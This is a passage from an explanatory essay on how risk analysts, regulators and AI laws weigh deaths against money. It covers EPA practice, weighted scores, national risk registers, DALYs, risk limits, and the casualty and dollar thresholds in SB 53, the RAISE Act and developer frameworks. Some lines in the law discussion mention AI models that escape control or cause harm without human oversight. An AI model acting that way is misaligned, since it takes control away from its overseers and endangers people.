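Very small risks cause the opposite problem. Broome points out that people may ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of death and ask for no compensation. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count the cost as zero. Event D's risk to each person is about as small, so survey respondents might place no value on avoiding it, despite its 1,000 expected deaths a year. The modeller should use a VSL from risks that people notice, and assume that the value of avoiding a smaller risk falls in proportion to its size.

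### A regulator that stopped pricing deaths

In January 2026 the EPA published new limits on pollution from gas turbines in its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). In the rule's economic analysis (EPA, 2026), the agency announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone.

The EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision". It lists uncertainties about how much harm pollution does at low levels and how to value deaths. It particularly criticises using one average benefit per ton for the whole country, because the harm depends on where the pollution goes and how many people live there. The agency plans to resume pricing the harm once it is confident enough in its models. It is therefore objecting to the quality of the estimates, since it would have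 no reason to wait for better models if it thought life and money were incommensurable.

The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, denied that the agency had stopped valuing lives. According to the Vox journalist Umair Irfan, he wrote that it still considers lives saved when it sets limits on pollution. The law supports part of his point, because it allows a regulator to protect lives without pricing them. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress didn't base most clean air standards on a comparison of costs with priced health benefits. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on pollution in the air.

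Critics reply that when costs are given in dollars and a benefit is not, the benefit counts as zero. A New York Times headline put the new value of a human life at zero dollars. Christa Hasenkopf of the University of Chicago told Irfan that people can't compare costs with benefits unless both are in dollars. Under the previous administration, the EPA estimated that its 2024 limits on fine particles would bring $46 billion in health benefits by 2032. Without that number, the analysis of such a rule would mainly show its cost to companies.

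The turbine analysis illustrates the problem on a small scale. The EPA estimates that the rule will save a net $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. The savings come from looser limits on some large, efficient turbines, which save $53 million to $106 million in fuel after subtracting their extra purchase cost but emit more nitrogen oxides. The EPA acknowledges that the extra pollution is harmful but doesn't put a dollar value on the harm. At the agency's earlier value of roughly $11.7 million per death, five to nine extra deaths would cancel the savings from these turbines.

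The number of deaths may be far smaller than that, and the rule as a whole is expected to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. But readers can't check how many deaths the rule would cause or prevent, because the analysis reports emissions in tons and describes the health effects only in words.

Zeldin is right that not pricing a life isn't the same as not valuing it, and his critics are right that a life without a price counts as zero in the final sum. The EPA could have satisfied both by reporting the expected number of deaths beside the costs. Doubts about whether money can measure a life are a reason to leave out the price, but not the death count. If the number of deaths is uncertain, the agency can give a range.

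### What can still be ranked

Even if the objection succeeds and no single exchange rate is correct, some rates are still unacceptable. It would be absurd to value a death at $1, or so highly that a country would spend everything it had to prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that the defensible rates run from $5 million to $20 million per death.

The developer can still rank most of its risks by expected loss. Only the order of A and B is unsettled, because it reverses at $12.5 million per death, which is inside this range.

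The choice of rate also affects only some decisions about safeguards. The $1 billion safeguard against D is worth buying at every rate in the range. A safeguard that eliminates B is worth buying at every rate if it costs less than $14 million a year, and at no rate if it costs more than $26 million. Between those prices, including the $18 million in the earlier example, the decision depends on the rate.

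The developer cannot put a single total on its expected loss, which could be anything from $5.2 billion to $20.3 billion a year. Further research would not reduce that range to one correct figure. When the range leaves a choice open, the developer needs other grounds for deciding, such as whether the people at risk have agreed to bear that risk.

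## What can be shown instead of a single monetary axis?

A developer that can't defend one exchange rate between deaths and dollars can plot them on two separate graphs, use a weighted score or a scale from 1 to 5, or report a ratio that lets readers set their own price on a death. Most of these options still involve comparing deaths with money, and the comparison can be harder to find than a stated price.

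### Separate curves for money and deaths

The simplest alternative is to draw the money curve and the F-N curve side by side. TU Delft calls a risk curve for financial damage an FD curve, and points out that any measurable quantity can have its own curve. A curve for floods could show square kilometres of wetland under water, but area may be a poor guide to the damage because a wetland's recovery depends on how often it floods.

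The invented developer's money curve shows a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year, and its F-N curve shows a 0.1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths. Neither graph requires a monetary value for a death. But a reader can't tell from the two graphs whether the money and the lives would be lost in the same year.

Suppose a rival developer has the same events A, B and D, but two independent events in place of C. One costs $20 billion and kills nobody, the other kills 5,000 people and costs nothing, and each has a 0.1% chance per year. The two companies have exactly the same money curve and F-N curve. But the chance of losing more than $1 billion and more than 1,000 lives in the same year is about 1 in 1,000 for the original developer and 1 in 90,000 for the rival. The curves alone show only that this chance is between zero and 0.1%.

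A government planning for emergencies would want to know which company it was dealing with, because it may need money for hospitals in the same year that tax revenue collapses. The two companies have the same expected total loss at any exchange rate between deaths and dollars, but the tails differ. At $14.2 million per death, the chance of a total loss above $80 billion is 1 in 1,000 for the original developer and 1 in 90,000 for the rival.

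The modeller can supply the missing information by publishing joint probabilities, which are points on the surface that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The joint probabilities for the invented developer are as follows.

| Money lost in the year | Any number of deaths, or none | At least one death | More than 1,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 11.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
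| More than $200 million | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| More than $600 million | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| More than $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The first two columns of percentages are the same below the top row, so every year with losses above $200 million also has deaths. Some researchers who model AI risk stop here and keep casualties as their unit. But the table doesn't show whether A or B is the worse risk, or whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

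### Weighted scores

Multi-attribute utility gives every outcome a single score without requiring anyone to put a price on it. The standard textbook is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Textbooks usually score how good an outcome is, but the same formulas can score how bad it is.

Suppose the worst outcome under consideration is a loss of $100 billion and 10,000 deaths. Let *h*_M be the money lost as a fraction of $100 billion, and *h*_N the deaths as a fraction of 10,000. The additive form of the harm score is

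*S* = *w*_M*h*_M + *w*_N*h*_N,

where the weights *w*_M and *w*_N add up to 1. No harm scores 0 and the worst outcome scores 1.

To find the weights, an analyst asks the directors to imagine the worst outcome for both deaths and money, then choose which of the two losses they would reduce to zero. Suppose they choose the deaths, and say that removing the money loss would be worth two thirds as much. The weights are then 0.6 for deaths and 0.4 for money.

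These answers contain an exchange rate. One death adds 0.6/10,000 to the score, and $1 billion adds 0.4/100. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.015, so a death counts for 0.015 of $1 billion, or $15 million. In general,

*v* = (*w*_N/*w*_M) × (largest money loss/largest number of deaths).

Multiplying the score by $250 billion converts it back to *M* + *vN*, with *v* equal to $15 million per death, so the directors have set a price on each death even if they would have refused to name one.

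The price per death also depends on the ranges. To include event D, the analyst must extend them to $10 trillion and 100 million deaths. If the directors treat the weights as their general view of lives and money, and keep them at 0.6 for deaths and 0.4 for money, the price falls to $150,000. To keep it at $15 million, the weight on deaths must rise to about 0.993. So if an analyst asks how much "safety" matters compared with "cost" without giving the ranges, the resulting weights don't determine a price.

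The additive form is right only for people who don't care how harms combine. Suppose one coin toss decides between no harm and losing both $100 billion and 10,000 lives, while another decides between losing only the money and losing only the lives. As the lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* explain, each gamble has a 50% chance of each harm, and only the combination differs. The additive score is 0.5 for both, so someone who prefers the second gamble because it rules out suffering both losses together needs a different formula. The notes consider the additive form reasonable when there is little uncertainty, and a useful first approximation in complex problems.

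This condition, called additive independence, also determines whether separate curves are enough. If it holds, the expected score depends only on the two curves, and the original developer and its rival are equally dangerous. If it fails, the reader needs the joint probabilities.

The multiplicative form allows for combinations. For two harms it is

*S* = *w*_M*h*_M + *w*_N*h*_N + (1 − *w*_M − *w*_N)*h*_M*h*_N.

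In a multiplicative utility function, the weights don't have to add up to 1, and the difference between 1 and their sum applies when both harms happen together. This form requires mutual utility independence, which means that someone's preferences between gambles over money stay the same whatever number the deaths are fixed at, and the same holds with money and deaths swapped. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions that people can check by considering only two harms at a time, or gambles over one, and applies them to a decision about Mexico City's airport with six measures of success.

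With weights of 0.3 for money and 0.5 for deaths, the remaining 0.2 is the extra harm of suffering both. The coin toss that risks everything now scores 0.5 and the one that separates the harms scores 0.4, so the directors prefer to separate them. The exchange rate between deaths and money now depends on what has already been lost. The first death counts as much as a loss of $16.7 million if no money has been lost, and $23.3 million if $100 billion has been lost. After 10,000 deaths and no monetary loss, the rate is $10 million per death.

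The multiplicative formula can give perverse results outside the range its weights were chosen for. Suppose the developer's product brings society a gain of $300 billion, which the modeller enters as a negative loss. Every additional death then lowers the harm score. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that, unless the formula is additive, preferences must reverse like this somewhere if scores have no upper or lower limit. AI developers should be especially careful with the multiplicative formula because their products might bring enormous gains or do enormous damage.

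Weighted scores are most useful for harms that have no market price. For example, experts can describe several levels of lost trust in the courts, and the directors can assign a weight to the move from the worst level to the best without giving it a price. But the weights reflect the directors' judgment, and the people at risk might choose very different ones.

### National risk registers

Governments often use classes of severity instead of dollars and deaths. The Netherlands and Britain have led this kind of national assessment since 2007, as Vlek recounts in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013). The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact, from human welfare to international relations. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale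 Veiligheid* (2022), a guide by Dutch research institutes and intelligence services, uses five classes for each of 18 kinds of impact.

| Class | British deaths | British economic cost | Dutch deaths | Dutch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds | Under 10 | Under €50 million |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion |
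| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | Billions | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

Unlike the Swiss method, these scales don't explicitly put a price on a death. But if deaths and costs in the same class are equally bad, the class boundaries imply a price. The Dutch boundaries match 10 deaths with €50 million and 10,000 deaths with €50 billion, which is €5 million per death throughout.

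The price per death implied by the British scale rises with the size of the disaster. The top of class 1 matches 8 deaths with £10 million, or £1.25 million each. The price doubles at each subsequent class limit, reaching £10 million per death at the top of class 4, because the limit for deaths rises about fivefold from one class to the next while the limit for cost rises tenfold. Raising the number of deaths to a power of about 1.4 would have the same effect. The British scale therefore builds in catastrophe aversion, perhaps unintentionally.

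The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the classes. The UK government's older *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* took the plain average of five scores. With the 2025 classes, event B scores 2 for deaths and 3 for cost, an average of 2.5. An event that killed 5,000 people and cost nothing would score 5 and 0, which also average 2.5. Each step up the scale represents a much larger increase in harm than the one before, so averaging the scores makes a terrible result on one measure look moderate.

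The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes combining seven scores into one, but doesn't give the weights. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe consequences now drive the overall score. This avoids the problem with averages. But if only the highest score counts, A and B both get an overall score of 3 because of their costs, and B's 40 deaths make no difference.

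The new edition appears to keep the same classes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new edition rates a cyber-attack on water infrastructure as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

The British registers plot impact against likelihood, each in five classes. For accidents, the lowest likelihood class covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance in five years. Event C has a 0.5% chance in five years and falls in class 2, while D has a 0.005% chance and falls in class 1. The top impact class for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit, so C's 5,000 deaths and D's 100 million both get the highest impact score. C therefore looks like the worse risk on the chart, although D has 200 times as many expected deaths.

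This fault is serious for an AI developer, but less so for the people who use the register. They plan for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely versions of each risk. A disaster on the scale of D would also overwhelm any plan they made. The register covers only sudden emergencies, and the government assesses AI's slower effects on society separately.

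The Dutch guide contains other judgements that a developer might not want to copy. It counts the deaths of residents of the Kingdom wherever they happen, but not the deaths of foreigners. Its costs include payments made when people die, which may count some of the harm twice. It also puts a large-scale, politically motivated intrusion into vital companies' networks in the same top class as disasters that kill more than 10,000 people, even if the intruders do nothing with their access. The guide scores any consequences of the intrusion separately, so this rating is defensible as a warning sign, but it would be absurd to read it as a claim that the two are equally bad.

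### Years of healthy life

Public health researchers combine deaths and illness without money by using disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total is

DALYs = years of life lost + (number of cases × severity × duration),

where severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Take the earlier version of event B, with 40 deaths and 400 injuries. If each death takes away 40 years and each injury has a severity of 0.1 for 40 years, the deaths count as 1,600 DALYs and so do the injuries, for a total of 3,200.

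A curve of DALYs lets a reader compare an accident that injures thousands with one that kills a few. Someone still has to decide how bad each injury is. Like a constant value per year of life, the curve gives more weight to a child's death than to a pensioner's.

DALYs don't include financial losses, so event A counts as zero. To include them, the analyst could use the cost of saving a year of healthy life elsewhere. If a health service can save one for $50,000, A's $200 million counts as 4,000 DALYs, because it could have paid for that many. This values a death with 40 years left at $2 million. Measuring in DALYs instead of dollars still requires an exchange rate, though it may make it easier to remember what the money could have bought.

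### Cost per death prevented

When someone has to choose between safeguards, an analyst can report what each one costs per death it prevents:

(cost of the safeguard − expected financial losses avoided)/expected deaths prevented.

The table adds an invented safeguard that eliminates event C to the two from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Financial losses avoided | Deaths prevented | Net cost per death prevented |
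|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of D | $1 billion | $50 million | 500 | $1.9 million |
| Eliminates C | $60 million | $20 million | 5 | $8 million |
| Eliminates B | $18 million | $10 million | 0.8 | $10 million |

Readers can apply their own price for preventing a death. Someone who would spend up to $9 million to prevent one should buy the safeguards against D and C. A regulator with a fixed budget doesn't need a price, because it can start with the safeguard that has the lowest cost per death prevented and work upward until the money runs out. This will save roughly as many lives as the budget allows, unless one large safeguard uses up most of the budget.

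The ratio can mislead when the options are different versions of the same safeguard. Suppose a weaker version of the safeguard against D costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of D by a fifth. It prevents 200 expected deaths at a net cost of $900,000 each. The stronger version looks acceptable to someone with a limit of $2 million per death, because it averages $1.9 million. But moving from the weaker version to the stronger one costs a net $770 million and prevents 300 more expected deaths. That is about $2.6 million for each additional death prevented, which is over the limit, so that person should buy the weaker version.

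Ratios also fail when a safeguard saves money overall. Suppose two safeguards each save a net $5 million a year, but one prevents 1 death and the other prevents 10. Their net costs per death prevented are −$5 million and −$500,000, so ranking by lowest ratio would put the worse safeguard first. The analyst should take such safeguards off the list and recommend them without a ratio.

The result still depends on D's uncertain probability. At 1 in a million a year, the $1 billion safeguard would cost $19.9 million per death prevented. The ratio also weights all deaths equally, whether or not the people who died had accepted the risk.

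### Limits that savings can't offset

In every method so far that ranks options, a large enough saving can outweigh additional deaths. A regulator can instead prohibit some risks whatever the saving. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a Dutch proposal with three criteria. The first limits each person's risk so that nobody bears a disproportionate share, the second limits the chance of accidents with many deaths, and the third uses economic optimisation to balance the costs and benefits of reducing risk further.

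This kind of limit protects people whose deaths would otherwise be acceptable if they saved someone else enough money. It also partly answers the complaint that companies trade lives for profit, because a company over the limit can't use its profits as a defense.

A rule that no saving can justify any chance of a death would prohibit almost everything, since even delivering a parcel carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. The rule must therefore allow risks below some threshold, and choosing that threshold requires weighing deaths against savings, which the rule was supposed to avoid. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a policy of reducing individual risks to 1 in a million by 2010, while a new aviation law allowed 1 in 100,000. The tenfold difference suggests that lawmakers gave some weight to the cost of meeting the stricter limit around airports.

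Limits on each person's risk also work badly for disasters that could kill anyone. Event D's risk to each person is about 1 in 8 million a year, well below a limit of 1 in a million. Even a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of human extinction would meet that limit.

Limits on large accidents have the opposite problem. If a regulator extended the steep Dutch line from the earlier section to 100 million deaths, it would tolerate D only once in 10¹⁹ years, which is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. No developer could show that its product met such a limit. This may be the right result for someone who thinks no company should build a product that could kill 100 million people. But the limit is then a ban, and calling it one would be more honest than asking for evidence that can't exist.

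A regulator could choose something in between, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing more than a million people. The invented developer would just meet this limit and need to do nothing more. A company with a 10% higher risk would have to spend whatever it took to comply or withdraw its product, even though nobody can estimate such chances to within 10%. If ten developers each had an independent risk exactly at the limit, the public would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 of such a disaster. The regulator therefore needs to limit the industry's total risk and divide that limit between companies.

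Some safety goals leave out probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can use this goal to look for single points of failure and add backups. But suppose event B happens only when two independent safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a 14% chance of failing that year. The design meets the goal, but B still has about a 2% chance of happening that year.

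### A range of exchange rates

A developer can also keep the formula *M* + *vN* but use a range of values for *v* instead of a single one. One outcome then counts as worse than another only if it is worse at every value in the range.

Suppose plan X leads to 40 deaths and a loss of $500 million, and plan Y leads to no deaths and a loss of $1.5 billion. X is worse only if a death counts for more than $25 million, which is the $1 billion difference in losses divided by 40 deaths. If the range of values for a death runs from $3 million to $100 million, the developer can't rank the plans. With the narrower range of $5 million to $20 million from the previous section, Y is worse at every value in it.

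To compare two outcomes across the range of *v*, we only need to check its two ends. The difference between the two outcomes is (*M*₁ − *M*₂) + *v*(*N*₁ − *N*₂), which is a straight line in *v*, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between. Each simulated year's total also never falls as *v* rises, so the curves for all other values in the range lie between those at $3 million and $100 million.

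With three or more options, comparing them in pairs isn't enough to find every option that can be dropped. A third plan, Z, has 25 deaths and a loss of $1.2 billion. Z is better than X if a death is valued at more than about $47 million, and better than Y if a death is valued at less than $12 million. Pairwise comparison keeps Z because neither X nor Y beats it at every value. But Z is never the best of the three, since X is best below $25 million and Y is best above it. The developer can therefore drop Z without settling the price of a death.

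Choosing the two ends of the range is still a value judgement. A wide range leaves more choices open, and a developer could narrow it until it gives the answer they want. Publishing the rate at which each decision changes, here $25 million for X and Y, guards against this.

### Choosing between the alternatives

| Method | What it lets someone do | Judgement it still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and joint curves | See how likely each harm is, alone and together | Whose deaths and losses to count |
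| Multi-attribute utility | Rank every option, including harms without prices | An exchange rate, set by the weights and ranges |
| Classes of severity | Compare many kinds of harm quickly | Where the classes begin and how scores combine |
| DALYs | Add injuries and illness to deaths | How bad each injury is, and that years count rather than lives |
| Cost per death prevented | Get the most safety from a fixed budget | That all deaths count equally |
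| Limits | Rule out some risks whatever they save | How much risk to allow |
| Range of exchange rates | Settle choices that don't depend on the exact price | The ends of the range |

What to show depends on the decision. For the hypothetical developer's safety budget, cost per death prevented is the most useful measure because it ranks the safeguards without putting a price on a death. A limit on risk is more suitable for deciding whether to release the product at all, since people who never agreed to the risk have a claim to protection that a cheap safeguard doesn't satisfy. A hospital service preparing for emergencies mainly needs the joint probabilities and the number of people injured.

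The developer can keep most of these choices open by adding injuries to its yearly records of money and deaths. If its experts record only a severity class, the developer loses those choices, because a score of 5 could mean 1,001 deaths or 100 million.

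## How do AI laws and developers compare deaths with money?

If the deaths and costs in one class of a severity scale are equally bad, the boundaries of that class imply a price per death. Several AI laws and company safety policies allow the same calculation because they put a number of casualties beside a sum of money.

### The thresholds and their ratios

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. Companies that train such models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level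 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

Sources give different thresholds for New York's RAISE Act because the state amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 with a threshold of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. She signed amendments in March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's law, with enforcement from January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency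 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) both give California's threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

Some developers have set their own thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework focuses on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

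| Document | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
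| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | $10 million |

OpenAI's wording is too loose to give a single ratio of dollars to deaths. A thousand deaths and $100 billion give $100 million per death, but "thousands" could mean 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" could mean $900 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from about $11 million to $900 million per death.

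Other developers avoid numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the policies of three companies. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining how much harm is severe. For its higher threshold on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The comparison with COVID-19 indicates the rough scale, but it is unclear whether a disaster that killed fewer people and cost more would count.

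The US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death falls between xAI's ratio and California's. This doesn't necessarily mean that California's legislators value a life more highly than the department does, or that xAI values it less.

### Why the ratio isn't a price

The "or" in SB 53 can join conditions that are each sufficient without implying that they are equally bad. Similarly, a school might close if more than 20 centimetres of snow falls or if the boiler breaks, even if the head teacher doesn't consider the two equally bad.

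No exchange rate between deaths and money could produce California's rule. If the law covered every incident whose total loss, *M* + *vN*, exceeded some limit, every covered incident would have a larger total than every uncovered one. An incident with 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage crosses neither of the law's thresholds. An incident with 51 deaths and no damage crosses one, but its total is larger only if a death counts for more than $1 billion. An incident with no deaths and damage of $1 billion plus one dollar also crosses a threshold, but its total is larger only if a death counts for less than two cents, and no value of *v* meets both conditions.

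Event B in the invented example kills 40 people and costs $500 million, so it is below both thresholds even if the whole cost is property damage. At $20 million per death, its total is $1.3 billion, more than the $1.02 billion for an event with 51 deaths and no damage.

Both state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so the ratio is $20 million per death only if everyone affected dies. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, 50 serious injuries are equivalent to five deaths, and the ratio becomes $200 million per death. At the same weight, 10 deaths and 40 serious injuries give a ratio of about $71 million per death. Event B, with 40 deaths, would cross California's threshold if it also seriously injured 11 people.

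The laws also leave out some financial losses. SB 53 counts damage to property, tangible or intangible, but a loss curve for everyone affected would also include lost earnings and the cost of the emergency response. New York's amended act excludes falls in the value of shares. If $1 billion of property damage usually came with $2 billion of other losses, 50 casualties would correspond to $3 billion in total losses, or $60 million per person.

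Another reason for doubt is that the implied ratio doubled between versions of SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people, and the Assembly's analysis of the later version gives more than 50, while the $1 billion stayed the same. The change made the law stricter about casualties, but it is poor evidence that legislators had come to value a life twice as much. New York's ratio then doubled when the state brought its act into line with California's, so the agreement between the two states isn't independent evidence either.

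Inflation will push the ratio back down. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money, and the ratio would be $14.9 million. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. By contrast, the Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life every year.

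Both laws also set separate thresholds for incidents that developers must report. These include any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, and there is no corresponding sum of money. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The number of casualties needed to meet a threshold therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. Officials may want to know about a single injury from a model that has escaped control because worse harm could follow, even if they would never require a company to plan its whole safety framework around one injury.

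The thresholds do support the weaker conclusion that the drafters thought either harm was serious enough without the other. They also show which harm qualifies at a smaller loss once deaths are converted to dollars. At $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths count for $710 million, somewhat below California's $1 billion. A thousand deaths count for $14.2 billion, far below the $100 billion at which OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" might begin. A financial disaster that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would not meet OpenAI's definition, although it would count as a much larger loss than the thousand deaths that do. OpenAI may have deliberately given priority to harm to people, or it may just have chosen large round numbers.

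Each threshold sets a size of loss on the horizontal axis of a loss exceedance curve, but not a probability on the vertical axis. The state laws cover a "material" risk without saying how probable that is. The invented developer has about a 0.1% yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people, and the same chance of one that costs more than $1 billion, because only C and D are large enough. Whether 0.1% is material would be a matter for legal argument. The thresholds also apply to single incidents, so they should be compared with the curve for the year's largest event, not the curve for yearly totals.

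### How researchers choose units

Researchers who model AI risk mostly avoid setting an exchange rate between deaths and money by using a different unit for each kind of harm. Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI estimate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. They measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars, which works well unless someone needs to compare cyberattacks with another kind of risk.

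A threshold can also limit how often an event happens without measuring deaths or money. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can check a design against this limit without counting passengers because crashes are similar events. AI disasters range from a stolen database to an epidemic, so a single limit on "failures" would mean little.

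Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use bands instead. As Murray and colleagues describe it, their method places each scenario in a ten-level matrix that combines the severity of the harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with its likelihood. The bands span orders of magnitude. To estimate the likelihood, an analyst multiplies the chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone then misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Chances of 50%, 2% and 10% give a likelihood of 0.1%. Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows but, as with national risk registers, their boundaries can imply a price per death. If a band is defined only by a word such as "catastrophic", each analyst has to choose that price.

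According to Anterola and colleagues, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It recommends using risk estimates to decide where to set limits on a model's capabilities, rather than to decide directly whether to release it. Anterola and colleagues adopt this approach and try to make different companies' thresholds comparable.

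For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much more damage an AI model would enable. For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed and cost $4 million each:

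50,000 × 10% × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion.

Adding up all ten kinds gives $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, so the total is closer to a worked example than a forecast. They compare it with SB 53's $1 billion, but acknowledge that the two measure different things. The law's figure is for a single incident, which is a point on the loss curve's horizontal axis, whereas theirs is an expected total for a year, which is the area under the curve. About 73% of their total comes from common attacks such as phishing and fraudulent emails, each of which does far less than $1 billion of damage. A model could cause $67.9 billion of expected harm a year without causing an incident that meets California's definition.

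The cyber estimate also leaves out deaths. The $500 billion covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. Omitting deaths hardly matters for phishing, but one of the ten kinds of attack is on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with an estimated loss of $3 billion per successful attack. If a blackout also killed 500 people, valuing each death at $14.2 million would add $7.1 billion and more than triple the loss. Counting only financial losses therefore affects the estimates for rare, severe attacks most, and those attacks determine the tail of the loss curve.

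For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties. They note that casualties could be converted to dollars using the value of a statistical life, but they don't do this because it would add a parameter they call "contestable". Instead, they link cyber harm to SB 53's $1 billion threshold and biological harm to its threshold of 50 deaths, and argue that this gives the two a common basis.

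This link brings back the exchange rate that they wanted to avoid. Suppose another team estimated that a model would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks. That is 20 times the law's casualty threshold, while the cyber risk's $67.9 billion is about 68 times its money threshold. Anyone who concludes from these multiples that the cyber risk is worse has valued a death at $20 million. If a death is valued at more than $67.9 million, the biological risk is worse. The law's two thresholds are useful for deciding whether each risk deserves attention, but using them to rank the risks puts a price on a death.

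### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a loss exceedance curve that includes deaths. Murray and colleagues observe that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for risk. A typical threshold is reached when a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. It doesn't specify the probability that a novice will try or the number of people who would die.

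A developer would have trouble drawing the curve for biological harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that successful, sophisticated biological attacks are practically unknown in the modern era, so nobody can check an estimate of how often they happen, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. The researchers therefore give no expected number of casualties. Even their cyber figures are single estimates for each kind of attack, without the range of outcomes that a curve needs.

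SB 53 doesn't require a curve either. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but the law doesn't require these to include probabilities or expected deaths. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials could see a curve that isn't made public.

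In 2025, the outside evaluator METR compared twelve developers' safety policies. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts don't measure how many deaths or how much financial loss any developer would tolerate.

SaferAI asks about tolerance more directly. It rates developers partly on whether they state the risk they will accept as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. xAI's figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion only partly meets this criterion, because it gives a severity without a probability. A company should publish both numbers as well as their product, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 million people has the same product as a certainty of killing 1,000.

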